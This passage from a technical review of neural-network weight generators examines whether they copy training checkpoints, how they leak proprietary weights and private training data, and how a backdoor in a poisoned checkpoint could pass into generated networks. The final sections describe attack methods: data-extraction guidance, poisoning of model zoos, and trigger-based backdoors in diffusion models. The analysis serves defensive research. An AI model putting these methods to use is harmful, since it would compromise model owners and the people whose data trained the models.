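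The Cartpole and CIFAR-10 generators could well be better than the MNIST one because their zoos are larger. These generators and their checkpoints are public, but Zeng and colleagues applied the noise baseline and the search over reorderings only to MNIST. The strongest claim that G.pt generalises has therefore not yet been checked with the tests that overturned the other claims.

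## Newer generators and the evidence that they do more than copy

Because of Zeng and colleagues' critique, developers of weight generators now have to show more than high accuracy, which a copy of a stored checkpoint would also have. Several studies from 2026 test for copying, and all report that their generators pass, but the tests differ greatly in how much copying they would catch.

### A zoo built to expose copying

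Biggs and colleagues designed their zoo of GPT-2 language models so that they could predict how well a copying generator would score. The zoo has 100 models at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differ only in the blend of text and the random seed used in their last stage of training. In that stage, 20 of the 100 were trained on a single kind of text, four for each of the five kinds, and the other 80 each had a unique blend. The same 85 blends were used at all three sizes.

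For each blend, the team set aside every model with that blend, trained a new flow model on the rest, and requested the missing blend. This took 85 generators per size, which was practical because each generator has only about 51,000 weights and trains in under two minutes.

Most blends occur once in the zoo, so a generator could memorize which stored model goes with which blend. Given a new blend, such a generator could at best return the stored model whose blend is closest, which is what the retrieval baseline does. A generator that only copies can therefore match retrieval but not beat it, provided that retrieval chooses from the same reduced zoo, as it does here.

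The error in the table is the percentage difference in perplexity between the supplied model and the real one the team had set aside, averaged over the five kinds of text.

| | 51 million weights | 124 million weights | 355 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's error, all 85 blends | 4.05% | 4.17% | 5.11% |
| Retrieval's error, all 85 blends | 5.75% | 5.79% | 6.01% |
| Blends on which the generator beat retrieval | 61 | 61 | 43 |
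| Generator / retrieval, 80 mixed blends | 2.66% / 4.43% | 2.57% / 4.26% | 3.39% / 4.37% |
| Generator / retrieval, 5 single-source blends | 26.27% / 26.83% | 29.79% / 30.38% | 32.65% / 32.23% |
| Difference between two real models with the same blend | 1.01% | 1.09% | 0.97% |

The generator clearly beats retrieval at the two smaller sizes. At the largest size, it wins on 43 of 85 blends, about what chance would give, and is better on average only because its wins are larger than its losses.

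Retrieval has one advantage over generation, because it returns a real model intact. Compressing a network into 50 numbers and expanding it again raises perplexity by 1.8 to 2.5 per cent, even before any generation takes place. The generated codes are not near-duplicates of training codes, since their average distance to the nearest training code is 73 to 94 per cent of the distance between neighbouring training codes.

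The generator does no better than retrieval when asked for an extreme blend that it has not seen, such as an all-French model. It has to extrapolate beyond every blend in its zoo, and its errors on these requests are about ten times those on mixed blends.

### Rewarding the right amount of spread

Average error has a weakness as a measure of a generator. Training is partly random, so a request for one blend has a range of correct answers, but a generator can minimise its average error by returning the same middling model every time. Biggs and colleagues therefore also use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a batch of generated models with the real one:

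CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|

Here y is the real model's result, X and X′ are the results of two generated models picked at random, and E means the average. Lower scores are better. The first term raises the score when generated results are far from y, and the second lowers it when they differ from each other.

Suppose the real value is 10. A generator that always produces 12 scores 2. One that produces 8 or 12 with equal probability is also off by 2 each time, but scores 2 − 1 = 1. One that produces 0 or 20 with equal probability scores 10 − 5 = 5, so variety helps only when it is about as wide as the uncertainty.

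The generators scored 3.10, 3.26 and 3.51, from the smallest size to the largest. Drawing on the whole zoo without regard to the blend scored 8.34, 8.38 and 8.83. The generators therefore use the requested blend. These scores don't show whether the generators copy. Biggs and colleagues say that no measure of spread could, so they rely on the retrieval control.

Other checks show that the generated models are not a faithful sample of what training would produce. A classifier could tell generated codes from real ones in 40 of 41 test cases. In the real zoo, models trained on a larger share of one kind of text have lower perplexity on that text. This effect is only 42 to 54 per cent as strong in the generated models, as if they had been pulled towards the zoo's average.

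### What the retrieval control leaves open

A generator could beat retrieval of any single stored model by averaging several of them, without having learned much. Biggs and colleagues test a weighted average of the single-source models, which has errors of 15 to 22 per cent. They do not test an average of the few models with the closest blends, which would be a much stronger baseline.

Averaging the weights of two models in this zoo often produces a better model. At each of three sizes, the team averaged 20 pairs of models with different blends. The average had lower perplexity than both original models in 18 pairs at the smallest size, 15 at the middle size and 5 at the largest. The generator's advantage over retrieval is also smallest at the largest size, which would be expected if part of that advantage came from averaging, but three sizes are too few to establish a link.

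The compression step was fitted on all 100 models, including the one the team held out, which also weakens the claim that the test blends were new to the system. The flow model was never given the held-out model's compressed code, but the decoder contains that model's weights. Retrieval did not have this advantage.

When the team also left test models out of the compression, those models ended up much farther from the rest, and statistical tests became more likely to classify the generator as a memoriser. The team regards this as a distortion of the tests. That may be right, but anyone who requests a new blend will face the same harder case, because no model with that blend will exist to contribute to the decoder.

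Shared training makes the task easier too. The common ancestor, without the final stage, comes within 11 to 13 per cent of the held-out models in perplexity, so the generator only has to supply the last adjustment. Late branching also keeps the models compatible. In all 120 pairs tested, the loss along the straight line between two models' weights never exceeded the linear interpolation of their losses. Unrelated models downloaded from a hub may well lack this property, so success on this zoo is weak evidence that the generator would work on them.

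Biggs and colleagues also ran the test devised by Meehan and colleagues, in which copying produces a strongly negative Z score. Their eight scores ranged from −2.7 to 4.0, and none reached −3, their threshold for copying. But each test had only four to nine held-out models. With four, Z cannot fall below −√12, or about −3.5, so even blatant copying could score only slightly below the threshold. Biggs and colleagues do not rely on this result.

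They also report that generated and real models perform equally well on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of picking the most likely continuation of a text. Both score 25 to 27 per cent, and random guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the test could hardly have shown a difference.

The retrieval control still supports the conclusion that, at the two smaller sizes, the generator does something more useful than returning the nearest stored model. The generator may, however, only be blending the nearest few.

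### Humanoid policies and noise at a matched distance

In *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the noise baseline to robot policies, which are networks that turn a robot's sensor readings into joint movements. They trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to walk, dance and perform a spin kick. For each motion, they did 750 separate training runs in simulation and kept eight late checkpoints from each, which gave 6,000 networks of 33,000 to 40,000 weights. An autoencoder compressed each network to a code of 2,048 numbers, and a diffusion model learned to generate new codes. The generated policies performed all three motions on a real robot with no further training.

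To test for copying, the team found the training network nearest to each generated one and measured the gap between them as an equivalent noise level:

σ = root mean square of (D − W)/s

D and W are corresponding weights in the generated and training networks, and s is the standard deviation of the weights in that part of the network. Noise of the same size was then added to training networks, and these were compared with the generated networks in simulation.

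| Motion | Matched noise level σ | Success: training networks | Success: training networks with matched noise | Success: generated networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.110 | 99.9% | 91.4% | 99.3% |
| Dancing | 0.078 | 99.8% | 86.5% | 94.1% |
| Spin kick | 0.090 | 99.7% | 78.3% | 94.3% |

The generated policies also followed the intended motions more accurately than the noisy copies did. This improves on G.pt, Hyper-Representations and HyperDiffusion, which had failed to beat this kind of baseline.

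The generated networks are nevertheless very close to stored ones. Two unrelated sets of weights with the same spread would differ by a σ of about √2 (1.4), more than ten times the values in the table. Cheng and colleagues fairly describe this modest result as "local generalization", meaning that the generator produces working networks very close to those it was trained on.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison may also be too generous, because it has no averaging baseline. P-diff beat the noise baseline too, but Zeng and colleagues matched its results by averaging checkpoints from its single training run. The humanoid zoo contains eight late checkpoints from every run, so a generator could get the same benefit by blending the checkpoints of one run, and the comparison cannot rule this out.

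### DeepWeightFlow: different errors, nearly identical weights

Gupta et al. built DeepWeightFlow with the criticism of p-diff's zoo in mind. They trained 100 networks per task from different random starts and kept only the final checkpoint of each. The system uses flow matching to generate complete networks, from small digit classifiers to a BERT language model with 118 million weights. Its ResNet-18 image classifiers reach 93.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 94.5 per cent for the networks it was trained on, but they perform at chance until the statistics that their normalisation layers use are recomputed.

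Gupta et al. deal with permutation symmetry by aligning the training networks to a reference with Git Re-Basin, an algorithm that searches for the ordering of hidden units that makes a network's weights overlap most with those of the reference. Finding the best orderings for all layers together is computationally intractable, so the algorithm adjusts one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until the orderings stop changing. For transformers, they use a related method, TransFusion, which pairs up the attention heads of two networks before reordering the units inside each head.

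Alignment mattered only for small generators. With the smallest generator, digit classifiers averaged 57.8 per cent accuracy after alignment and 25.5 per cent without it. With the largest, the figures were 96.17 and 96.19 per cent. Gupta et al. conclude that extra capacity can make up for the lack of alignment. Another possible explanation is that the largest generator could store each training network separately, so the networks did not need a common ordering.

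The distances in their appendix favour the less flattering explanation. With alignment, a training ResNet-18 is on average 28.0 away from the nearest other training network, while a generated ResNet-18 is 0.36 away from its nearest training network, about 77 times closer. For digit classifiers, the distances are 23.0 and 1.75, a ratio of about 13. HyperDiffusion, the clearest case of copying in Zeng and colleagues' study, had a ratio of about 16.

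*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* offers a general definition that makes the point sharper. That 2026 paper counts a generated item as memorised if

‖x − x₁‖² ≤ c·‖x − x₂‖²

where x₁ and x₂ are the closest and second-closest training items and c is a threshold between 0 and 1. A network 0.36 from one training ResNet must be at least 27 from any other, since the training networks are themselves about 28 apart. The ratio of the squared distances is then less than 0.0002, which would count as memorised under any threshold a tester would plausibly choose.

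The distances in the opposite direction are consistent with this. The average distance from a training ResNet to the nearest of the 100 generated ones is 13.3, with a standard deviation of 14.0. The large spread and an average far from both 0.36 and 28 suggest that roughly half of the training networks have a near-copy in the generated set and the others have none. We would expect about this result if the generator returned a slightly altered training network, picked more or less at random, each time.

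Gupta et al. present the same figures as evidence of diversity, relying mainly on error overlap. A generated ResNet's highest error overlap with any training network averages 0.63, well below the 1 that an exact copy would score. But this measure can make a near-copy look more original than it is, because small changes to a network can alter its answers on borderline images. Recomputing the normalisation statistics may add to this effect.

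Their noise comparison has a similar problem. In a plot of accuracy against error overlap, the generated digit classifiers fall in the same region as training networks with noise of scale 0.01 added. By Zeng and colleagues' standard, this result is what we would expect from a generator that copies. If 0.01 is the standard deviation, such noise moves a network of 26,506 weights by about 1.6, close to the measured 1.75. Gupta et al. reply that the generated networks' errors differ from those of the noisy copies. But the errors of two noisy copies of the same network would also differ from each other, so this difference does not show that the generator does more than copy.

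Piven and colleagues later trained DeepWeightFlow on 10,000 digit classifiers instead of 100, with the same architecture and training settings. A generator that had learned general rules should benefit from a hundred times as many examples, but the best of 72 configurations produced classifiers with an average accuracy of 72.9 per cent, and without alignment the accuracy was close to chance. In a separate experiment on another task, DeepWeightFlow was accurate when its zoo was small, but the networks it generated then nearly matched individual training networks in both errors and weights.

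### Accuracy, errors and weights together

Piven and colleagues' own generator has the strongest evidence of novelty so far. They score each generated network on its accuracy, its highest error overlap with any training network, and its highest weight similarity to any training network after Git Re-Basin has matched the hidden units. Weight similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The goal is to match the values that real, separately trained networks have when compared with one another.

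Each network thus becomes a point with three coordinates. The team pairs generated points with real ones so as to minimise the total squared distance, and converts the result into a joint score with a maximum of 1. Real networks that they had kept out of the zoo score between 0.98 and 0.995, which confirms that the measure recognises genuine novelty. These are the results for digit classifiers:

| Source of networks | Accuracy | Highest error overlap | Highest weight similarity | Joint score |
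|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 95.9% | 0.559 | 0.557 | 1 |
| Training networks with noise added | 92.2% | 0.403 | 0.971 | 0.54 |
| SANE | 93.9% | 0.470 | 0.941 | 0.59 |
| Piven and colleagues | 94.4% | 0.469 | 0.553 | 0.91 |

SANE is a later autoencoder from the group behind Hyper-Representations, and here it samples new codes close to those of stored networks. Its classifiers are almost indistinguishable from Piven and colleagues' in accuracy and error overlap, and only comparing the weights shows that they are near-copies of stored networks. Wang and colleagues credit SANE with good results "without overfitting" after training on several public zoos. That may be true of those zoos, but SANE did overfit on this one.

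On CIFAR-10, Piven and colleagues' generator has a joint score of 0.92, compared with 0.64 for the best competing system. The similarity scores of its 100 generated digit classifiers have a standard deviation of only 0.008. A single exact copy would have raised this to about 0.045, so none of the 100 is an exact copy. A sample of this size could still miss a copy that appears once in several thousand outputs.

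Another experiment is harder to explain by copying. The team trained one generator on 100,000 networks for 20 tasks, then used it to generate networks with hidden layers half as wide, or one and a half times as wide, as those in the zoo. No stored checkpoint had either shape, so the generator could not simply have reproduced one. The narrow networks averaged 79.0 per cent accuracy and the wide ones 82.4 per cent, against 83.2 per cent for the zoo's networks. The generator could still have reused individual hidden units, but it must at least have combined them in a new way.

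These networks are tiny, with 26,506 weights in the digit classifiers and 19,450 in the CIFAR-10 classifiers. The generated CIFAR-10 classifiers are about four percentage points less accurate than the real ones. Piven and colleagues expect the approach to work on larger networks but have not tried it, because they represent each network as a graph, which takes a lot of memory.

### Inheritance in a network that is new overall

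All of these tests give a whole network one score or a few, which a small copied part hardly affects. In the digit classifiers, each hidden unit in the first layer has 785 parameters, counting its incoming weights and bias, or about 3 per cent of the total. Suppose a generated network copied one of these units exactly but was otherwise as new as a separately trained network. If the unit also made up 3 per cent of the weight vector's squared length, the network's weight similarity would rise from 0.557 to about 0.570, which is about as much as real networks vary anyway.

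The behavioural measures, perplexity and error overlap, use ordinary test data, so they can't detect behaviour that appears only with an unusual input, such as a backdoor's trigger.

Better generalisation can even help a trait to spread, because a generator that has learned what its training networks have in common will reproduce those shared traits. Cheng and colleagues trained all the policies in their zoo under domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions to prepare a controller for the real world. They credit this for the generated policies' success on the real robot, although the generated policies were never trained that way. The explanation remains untested without a second generator, trained on policies that lacked randomisation, for comparison. If it is right, a harmful trait common to the whole zoo could pass to new networks in the same way.

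In Biggs and colleagues' design, some inheritance follows from the arithmetic. Every zoo member is the common ancestor w₀ plus an adjustment dᵢ from the final stage of training. A generated network is a weighted sum of members whose coefficients aᵢ add up to 1, so it equals

w₀ + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₁₀₀d₁₀₀

The generated weights include the full ancestor, whatever blend the user requests. The adjustments may suppress a flaw in the ancestor, but only as much as the final stage of training did in the zoo members. This is true even if the generator outperforms retrieval.

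If only one or a few checkpoints have a trait, a generator that copies will pass it on in full whenever it returns one of them, while a generator that combines many checkpoints might dilute it. None of these studies planted a harmful trait in part of a zoo and looked for it in the output, so they don't show how much, if at all, combining checkpoints dilutes such a trait.

Novelty also makes a fault harder to trace. A generated ResNet at a distance of 0.36 from one training network and 28 from the rest has an obvious source, and an investigator can examine that checkpoint and its records. Piven and colleagues' generated digit classifiers are no closer to their nearest training network than separately trained classifiers are. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers are only slightly closer, with a weight similarity of 0.630, compared with 0.609 for separately trained ones. A search for the closest checkpoint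 would therefore be unlikely to identify the source of a fault in these networks.

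## Leakage of proprietary weights and of the data behind them

A weight generator leaks when someone who can only use the generator obtains weights that their owner did not release, or facts about the private data behind those weights. *pFedGPA* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a federated learning system in which this could happen. In federated learning, organisations such as hospitals train models together without pooling their data. Each participant in this system trains a network on its own records and uploads the weights to a server. The server trains a diffusion model on all the uploaded weights and uses it to generate a personalised network for each participant. The records never leave the hospitals, but if the diffusion model memorised the uploaded weights, the server could send one hospital a near-copy of another's network.

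Leaks differ in how much they reveal. In verbatim recovery, the outsider gets the owner's actual weights, apart from small errors. In recovery of an equivalent network, the outsider gets different weights that behave the same way, which is enough for anyone who only wants to use the network. Membership inference reveals only that a particular checkpoint was in the zoo.

### How much of a zoo comes back out

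Zeng and colleagues measured how many training checkpoints a generator recovers, to test whether it could serve as compressed storage for them. They generated 20,000 networks with HyperDiffusion and matched each one to its nearest training checkpoint. Of the 2,749 training checkpoints, 129 (4.69 per cent) were never matched. With 50,000 networks from G.pt, 4,872 of 10,228 training checkpoints (47.63 per cent) were never matched.

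To interpret these figures, suppose that every output copied one checkpoint, chosen uniformly at random from a zoo of N. A given checkpoint would escape one draw with probability 1 − 1/N, and all m draws with probability

(1 − 1/N)^m ≈ e^(−m/N)

If every checkpoint were equally likely to appear, few would be missing. For HyperDiffusion, m/N is about 7.3, so only 0.07 per cent of the zoo, or two checkpoints, should be missing. For G.pt, m/N is about 4.9, which gives 0.75 per cent, or 77 checkpoints. Both observed shares are more than sixty times as high, so some checkpoints must appear far more often than others. Nearly half of the G.pt zoo never appeared, and the rest appeared nine times each on average.

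An average copying rate is therefore a poor measure of any one owner's exposure. Failing to find a checkpoint in a search is also weak evidence that it is safe. If the generator reproduces a checkpoint once in 100,000 samples on average, a search of 20,000 samples has an 18 per cent chance of finding it, but someone who generates a million networks will almost certainly obtain it.

The count is generous because Zeng and colleagues state no distance cut-off, so every output counts towards its nearest checkpoint, however far away that is. This matters little for HyperDiffusion, since they found nearly all of its outputs within a distance of 10 from a checkpoint. G.pt's outputs are much farther from its checkpoints, relative to the distances between those checkpoints. Its 52 per cent is therefore best taken as an upper limit on recovery in that sample, and some of the unevenness may reflect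 where the checkpoints lie more than how often G.pt copies them.

Zeng and colleagues also had the zoo to compare with. An outsider would not, but could look for outputs that nearly repeat one another. Two HyperDiffusion outputs within 10 of the same checkpoint are at most 20 apart, while outputs within 10 of different checkpoints are more than 30 apart, because the checkpoints themselves are more than 50 apart. An outsider should thus be able to find most of the copied networks by sorting the outputs into tight clusters.

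### Equivalent networks and membership

*VeilTune* (2026), a study of secure fine-tuning, shows that an equivalent network can be recovered in a setting other than weight generation. It examines protocols that keep a language-model adapter secret but reveal some intermediate values to the party supplying the data. The stronger of two attacks used those values to build a substitute adapter. On the hardest of four tasks, the substitute agreed with the secret adapter on 82.9 to 93.0 per cent of test inputs, compared with at most 72.4 per cent for a local model without the secret adapter. On the other three tasks, the substitute agreed on at least 93.9 per cent, but the local model agreed on up to 92.2 per cent, so here too agreement on easy tasks is weak evidence of copying.

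This kind of leak is hard to distinguish from ordinary success in a weight generator, because the generator is meant to produce networks that do the same job as those in its zoo. If a generated network made many of the same errors as one owner's network, that would be stronger evidence of a leak.

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given data point was in a model's training set. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) presented the first such attacks on generative models. *Generated Distributions Are All You Need for Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) reports an AUC above 0.99 against several image diffusion models. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random training item above a random item from outside the training set, so guessing scores 0.5.

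Nobody appears to have published an attack that tests whether a given checkpoint was in a weight generator's training zoo, but HyperDiffusion's distances suggest that it would be easy. Someone holding the checkpoint could generate many networks and measure the distance from the checkpoint to the closest one. If the checkpoint was in the zoo, some output will probably lie within about 10 of it. If the checkpoint was not in the zoo and is at least 50 from every member, then any output within 10 of a member must be at least 40 from the checkpoint. This simple attack would probably fail against Piven and colleagues' digit-classifier generator, whose outputs are no closer to the training networks than separately trained networks are, though more sophisticated attacks might still work.

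The attacker must already hold the checkpoint, so the attack yields no new weights. It could still expose a confidential arrangement, such as a company supplying networks to a competitor's model zoo. An owner who suspects unauthorised use could run the same test to gather evidence.

### From leaked weights to private data

How much a leaked checkpoint reveals about its training data depends on what it was trained to do. Each network in HyperDiffusion's zoo encodes the shape of one aeroplane by computing whether a given point in space is inside it. Anyone who obtains the weights can therefore recover the shape by using a standard algorithm to extract its surface. The shapes in this zoo come from a public collection, but a manufacturer's unreleased designs would be just as easy to extract from networks trained on them.

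Adapters can encode a person in much the same way. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues trained the synthetic-face adapters for *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024), and Grävinghoff and colleagues later reused them. Anyone with such an adapter and the right base model can make new pictures of the face it encodes.

Adapters generated from this zoo produced new faces, although some had the jawline, nose or eye shape of their nearest neighbour in the zoo. The team reduced each existing adapter to 1,000 numbers with principal component analysis and created new adapters by drawing each number from a normal distribution. This method had little room to memorise the zoo, because it stores about 100 million numbers and the zoo contains 6.5 billion. The comparison with neighbours relied on displayed examples, so it could have missed rare copies.

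Recovering actual training images takes more work. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, attack image generators that people have fine-tuned on a few pictures and shared online. If b is the noise that the base model predicts in a picture and f is the fine-tuned model's prediction, the attack uses

f + (w − 1)(f − b)

with w greater than 1. This exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed and steers generation towards the fine-tuning pictures. The attacker makes many images, groups similar ones and keeps the most central image of each group. The attack recovered about 20 per cent of the fine-tuning images in most cases, normally with the help of the training captions.

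In *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights*, Yao (2024) assumes that the attacker has no captions for the private photographs used in fine-tuning. Yao trained an encoder on public data to turn an adapter's weights into a stand-in for the text prompt. With it, the fine-tuned model produced images of the person in the photographs. The images were not copies, but Yao argues that revealing the person's identity already breaches privacy.

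Text can leak in a similar way. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) uses a hypernetwork that turns a document into an adapter. The paper decodes the adapter by attaching it to the base model and asking the model questions without supplying the document.

Other attacks recover only general facts. Putterman and colleagues, in *Learning on LoRAs* (2024), trained networks to predict attributes of the celebrity whose images an adapter was trained on, and the number of images used to train an adapter. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters on 18 datasets in five fields, such as medicine and computer code. A classifier using simple statistics of the weights identified which known dataset an adapter was trained on every time. For datasets the classifier had never seen, it named the right field 42 per cent of the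 time from weights and 64 per cent from generated text, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The result for weights is uncertain, because its more cautious confidence interval includes 20 per cent.

These attacks all start from original weights or from an adapter produced directly from a document. None starts from a near-copy made by a generator trained on a model zoo, where small errors might obscure traces of the training data. Measurements cover the whole path from generator to data only for HyperDiffusion, whose generated networks produced shapes nearly identical to the training shapes.

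### Differential privacy for a zoo

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what an algorithm releases. No study appears to have applied it to the zoo of a weight generator, but the definition carries over if each checkpoint counts as a record. Let M be the procedure that trains the generator, and let Z and Z′ be two zoos that differ in one checkpoint. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible generators,

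P(M(Z) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(Z′) ∈ S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. The guarantee covers anything people later do with the generator, however many networks they produce.

Even a loose differential privacy guarantee would limit verbatim copying. *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (2025) treats an ε of 10 as the largest value that still offers realistic guarantees. Since e^10 is about 22,000, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance when the generator is trained without a checkpoint could have a 2 per cent chance when it is trained with it. But a generator that never saw the checkpoint, or any relative of it, has practically no chance of reproducing its tens of thousands of weights almost exactly, so the limit on the chance of copying is close to δ. Membership inference is harder to rule out because it can exploit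 much fainter traces.

A useful guarantee would have to cover a checkpoint's relatives too, by protecting a whole training run or everything one owner contributed. G.pt's zoo holds 200 checkpoints from each run, so replacing one leaves 199 close relatives in place. P-diff's entire zoo comes from a single run, so a generator that hid that run's influence would have nothing to learn from. Even a guarantee this broad would not hide a base model from which every checkpoint in the zoo descends.

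Protecting privacy reduces accuracy, especially for small model zoos. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise to the update. In *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise*, Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa (2026) explain that for a fixed ε and number of steps, the noise in the averaged update is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of training records. The total noise also grows with the square root of the number of weights being trained. Both factors would make the noise large for HyperDiffusion's generator, which has 1.4 billion weights and was trained on 2,749 checkpoints.

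A smaller task shows how quickly the noise takes over. Suppose that a builder releases only the average of a zoo's codes, each 50 numbers long and scaled down to a length of at most 1. By the formula Nishikawa and colleagues give for averages, the noise added to each number needs a standard deviation of

s = √(8 ln(1.25/δ)) / (εN)

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, s must be 0.19 for a zoo of 100 checkpoints. Across 50 numbers, the noise then has a typical length of 1.4, which is more than the longest possible average. With 2,749 checkpoints, the typical length is only 0.05. Training a generator is far more demanding because it adds noise at every step.

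Nishikawa and colleagues use the formula to protect the private data given to a trained hypernetwork. They train the hypernetwork on public datasets, then have it generate an adapter for an image generator from a private dataset. The system averages short codes of the private images and adds noise once. With 128 private images, its adapters produced better pictures than adapters trained with DP-SGD. The guarantee covers only the private images. Leaving the hypernetwork's training data unprotected is harmless only because that data is public.

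*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2026) also uses hypernetworks as a defense. Each participant sends the server its hypernetwork's parameters but withholds its classifier and the private input from which the hypernetwork generates the rest of the network. In Lai and colleagues' system, by contrast, the server receives the participants' weights.

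Contributors could also train their checkpoints with differential privacy to protect the training data. Yao tested this and other defences on face adapters, and every defence that stopped the attack also stopped the adapter from generating the intended person. This is unsurprising because the adapter's purpose is to depict the person whose identity the defence is meant to hide.

Models with the same stated ε can also leak different amounts. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) compared image generators trained with identical privacy budgets and found that diffusion models revealed more about which images were in their training data than generative adversarial networks did. Many weight generators use diffusion, so a builder would need to run membership inference attacks as well as report ε.

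### Licences and what owners could prove

Wang and colleagues warn that memorised weights raise intellectual-property and copyright concerns, and they ask for model zoos with licensing records. They do not discuss whether a near-copy would count as a derived model. That probably depends on the licence's wording and on national law, and the answer may differ between copying a checkpoint into a zoo, distributing the generator, and distributing a generated network. HyperDiffusion's generator file contains no checkpoint as such, but 95 per cent of the checkpoints in its zoo turned up in its output, so distributing the generator comes close to distributing the zoo.

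Measurements can help answer the narrower factual question of whether one network came from another. The evidence is strongest when the output is a replica. HyperDiffusion's outputs, for example, are far too close to its training checkpoints for coincidence to be plausible. Closeness must be judged against other networks with the same ancestry, because two independent fine-tunes of a public model can be close without either being a copy. If the output is an even blend of 16 owners' checkpoints, each contributes a sixteenth of the weights, and a nearest-neighbour search may not single out any of them. If the output is a new solution, an owner's only evidence may be membership inference, which could show that the builder used the checkpoint but not that the output reproduces it.

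An owner could prepare for such a dispute by training 100 networks in the same way, releasing one at random and keeping the other 99 private. If the released network was never in the zoo, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest of the hundred to the generator's outputs. The test would be fair without any knowledge of how the generator works, but it is practical only for small networks or adapters.

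People whose data went into a checkpoint have a separate claim. Wu and colleagues argue that extracted images could be strong evidence that someone fine-tuned a model on them without permission. The dataset fingerprints that Rane found would be weaker evidence, because they still identified the dataset when Rane trained new adapters on largely different examples from it. They indicate the kind of data used but cannot establish that any particular record was included.

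## Inherited backdoors: when a poisoned checkpoint affects generated networks

When a generator copies a checkpoint, the checkpoint's owner loses control of the weights. If the checkpoint has a backdoor, the copy probably has it too, even though the user never saw the original and may not know it exists.

### What counts as inheritance

An inherited backdoor is a triggered behaviour that a generated network has because one or more checkpoints in the zoo had it. For classifiers, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the percentage of inputs from outside the attacker's chosen class that the network assigns to that class when the trigger is added.

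A generated network may respond to the trigger often without having inherited the backdoor, because some triggers also fool clean networks. A fair test would train two generators on zoos that are identical except that one contains the poisoned checkpoints and the other contains clean versions trained in the same way. If networks from the generator trained on the poisoned zoo responded more often to the trigger, the poisoned checkpoints would be the likely cause.

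An attacker can also put a backdoor in the generator itself. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) demonstrated this for image generators. The attacked model produces ordinary pictures until a trigger pattern appears in the generation process, then produces one the attacker chose. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a paper on defences, describes later attacks that use trigger words in the prompt. A weight generator with such a backdoor would produce sound networks for nearly every request but a sabotaged one for a particular task description or noise input. The attacker would need to tamper with the generator or its training, whereas an inherited backdoor requires only a poisoned file in the zoo. The trigger would also act earlier, when someone generates a network rather than when someone uses it.

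Malicious code in a model file is a separate problem from a backdoor. Some files on hubs use a format called pickle, which can run commands on the computer that opens them. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the newer SafeTensors format reduces this risk but does not address malicious behaviour in the weights. Malicious code in a file threatens the zoo builder who opens it, but it should not reach the generated networks, because the generator learns only from the weights, where a backdoor is stored.

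*Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a closer parallel in image generation. A diffusion model produces pictures that match the user's prompts but contain hidden triggers, and a classifier trained on these pictures acquires a backdoor. Here the attacker corrupts the image generator deliberately, and the victim still has to train a classifier. A weight generator can output the compromised network directly, even if its developer is honest.

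The argument that backdoors can pass through a weight generator has four premises:

1. The zoo contains a backdoored checkpoint.
2. The generator reproduces the weights that carry the backdoor.
3. The backdoor still works after decoding.
4. Ordinary tests of the generated network miss it.

### How a poisoned checkpoint could enter a zoo

Public hubs make it plausible that a shared checkpoint is poisoned. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that attackers can reliably backdoor adapters by poisoning their training data, and that users often deploy downloaded adapters after no more than a quick check.

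An attacker might not even need a popular upload, because Falk and colleagues did not check the accuracy or popularity of the models they downloaded. If a fraction p of eligible models had backdoors and the 2,000 used for training were a random sample, the chance of including at least one would be

1 − (1 − p)^2000

This probability is 86 per cent if one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and 18 per cent if one in ten thousand does. Nobody knows the real value of p. Many models on a hub are also fine-tuned from the same parent, so they are not independent. A single poisoned parent could be the source of several related checkpoints in one zoo.

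For most published generators, however, an attacker probably could not have added a poisoned checkpoint to the training collection. Han and colleagues list a dozen representative model zoos, all trained by research teams for study. The attacker's remaining route is to poison a pretrained model that the team starts from, which would put the backdoor in every checkpoint.

### What replicas, averages and compressed networks would keep

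The second and third premises depend on what the generator produces. The argument below is based on how generators work, not on experiments with a poisoned model zoo.

An exact replica of a poisoned checkpoint keeps the whole backdoor because it computes the same function for every input, including inputs with the trigger. This is true even if its hidden units are in a different order. In a near-copy, errors small enough to preserve ordinary accuracy would probably preserve a strong backdoor too, but a weak one might fail.

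Replicas of a poisoned checkpoint are rare, but each one contains the full backdoor. Suppose a generator copies checkpoints at random from a zoo of 2,749 (the size of HyperDiffusion's), one of which is poisoned. On average, one output in 2,749 would have the backdoor, and the average attack success rate over all outputs would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points. But if 10,000 people each requested a network, about four of them would receive a fully working backdoor. Because generators reproduce some checkpoints far more often than others, the real number could be zero or much higher.

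Averaging spreads the backdoor more thinly. Take n checkpoints fine-tuned from a common base w₀. Let dᵢ be the ordinary change that fine-tuning made to checkpoint i, and suppose that m of the checkpoints also carry the same extra change b, which produces the backdoor. Their average is

w₀ + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n + (m/n)·b

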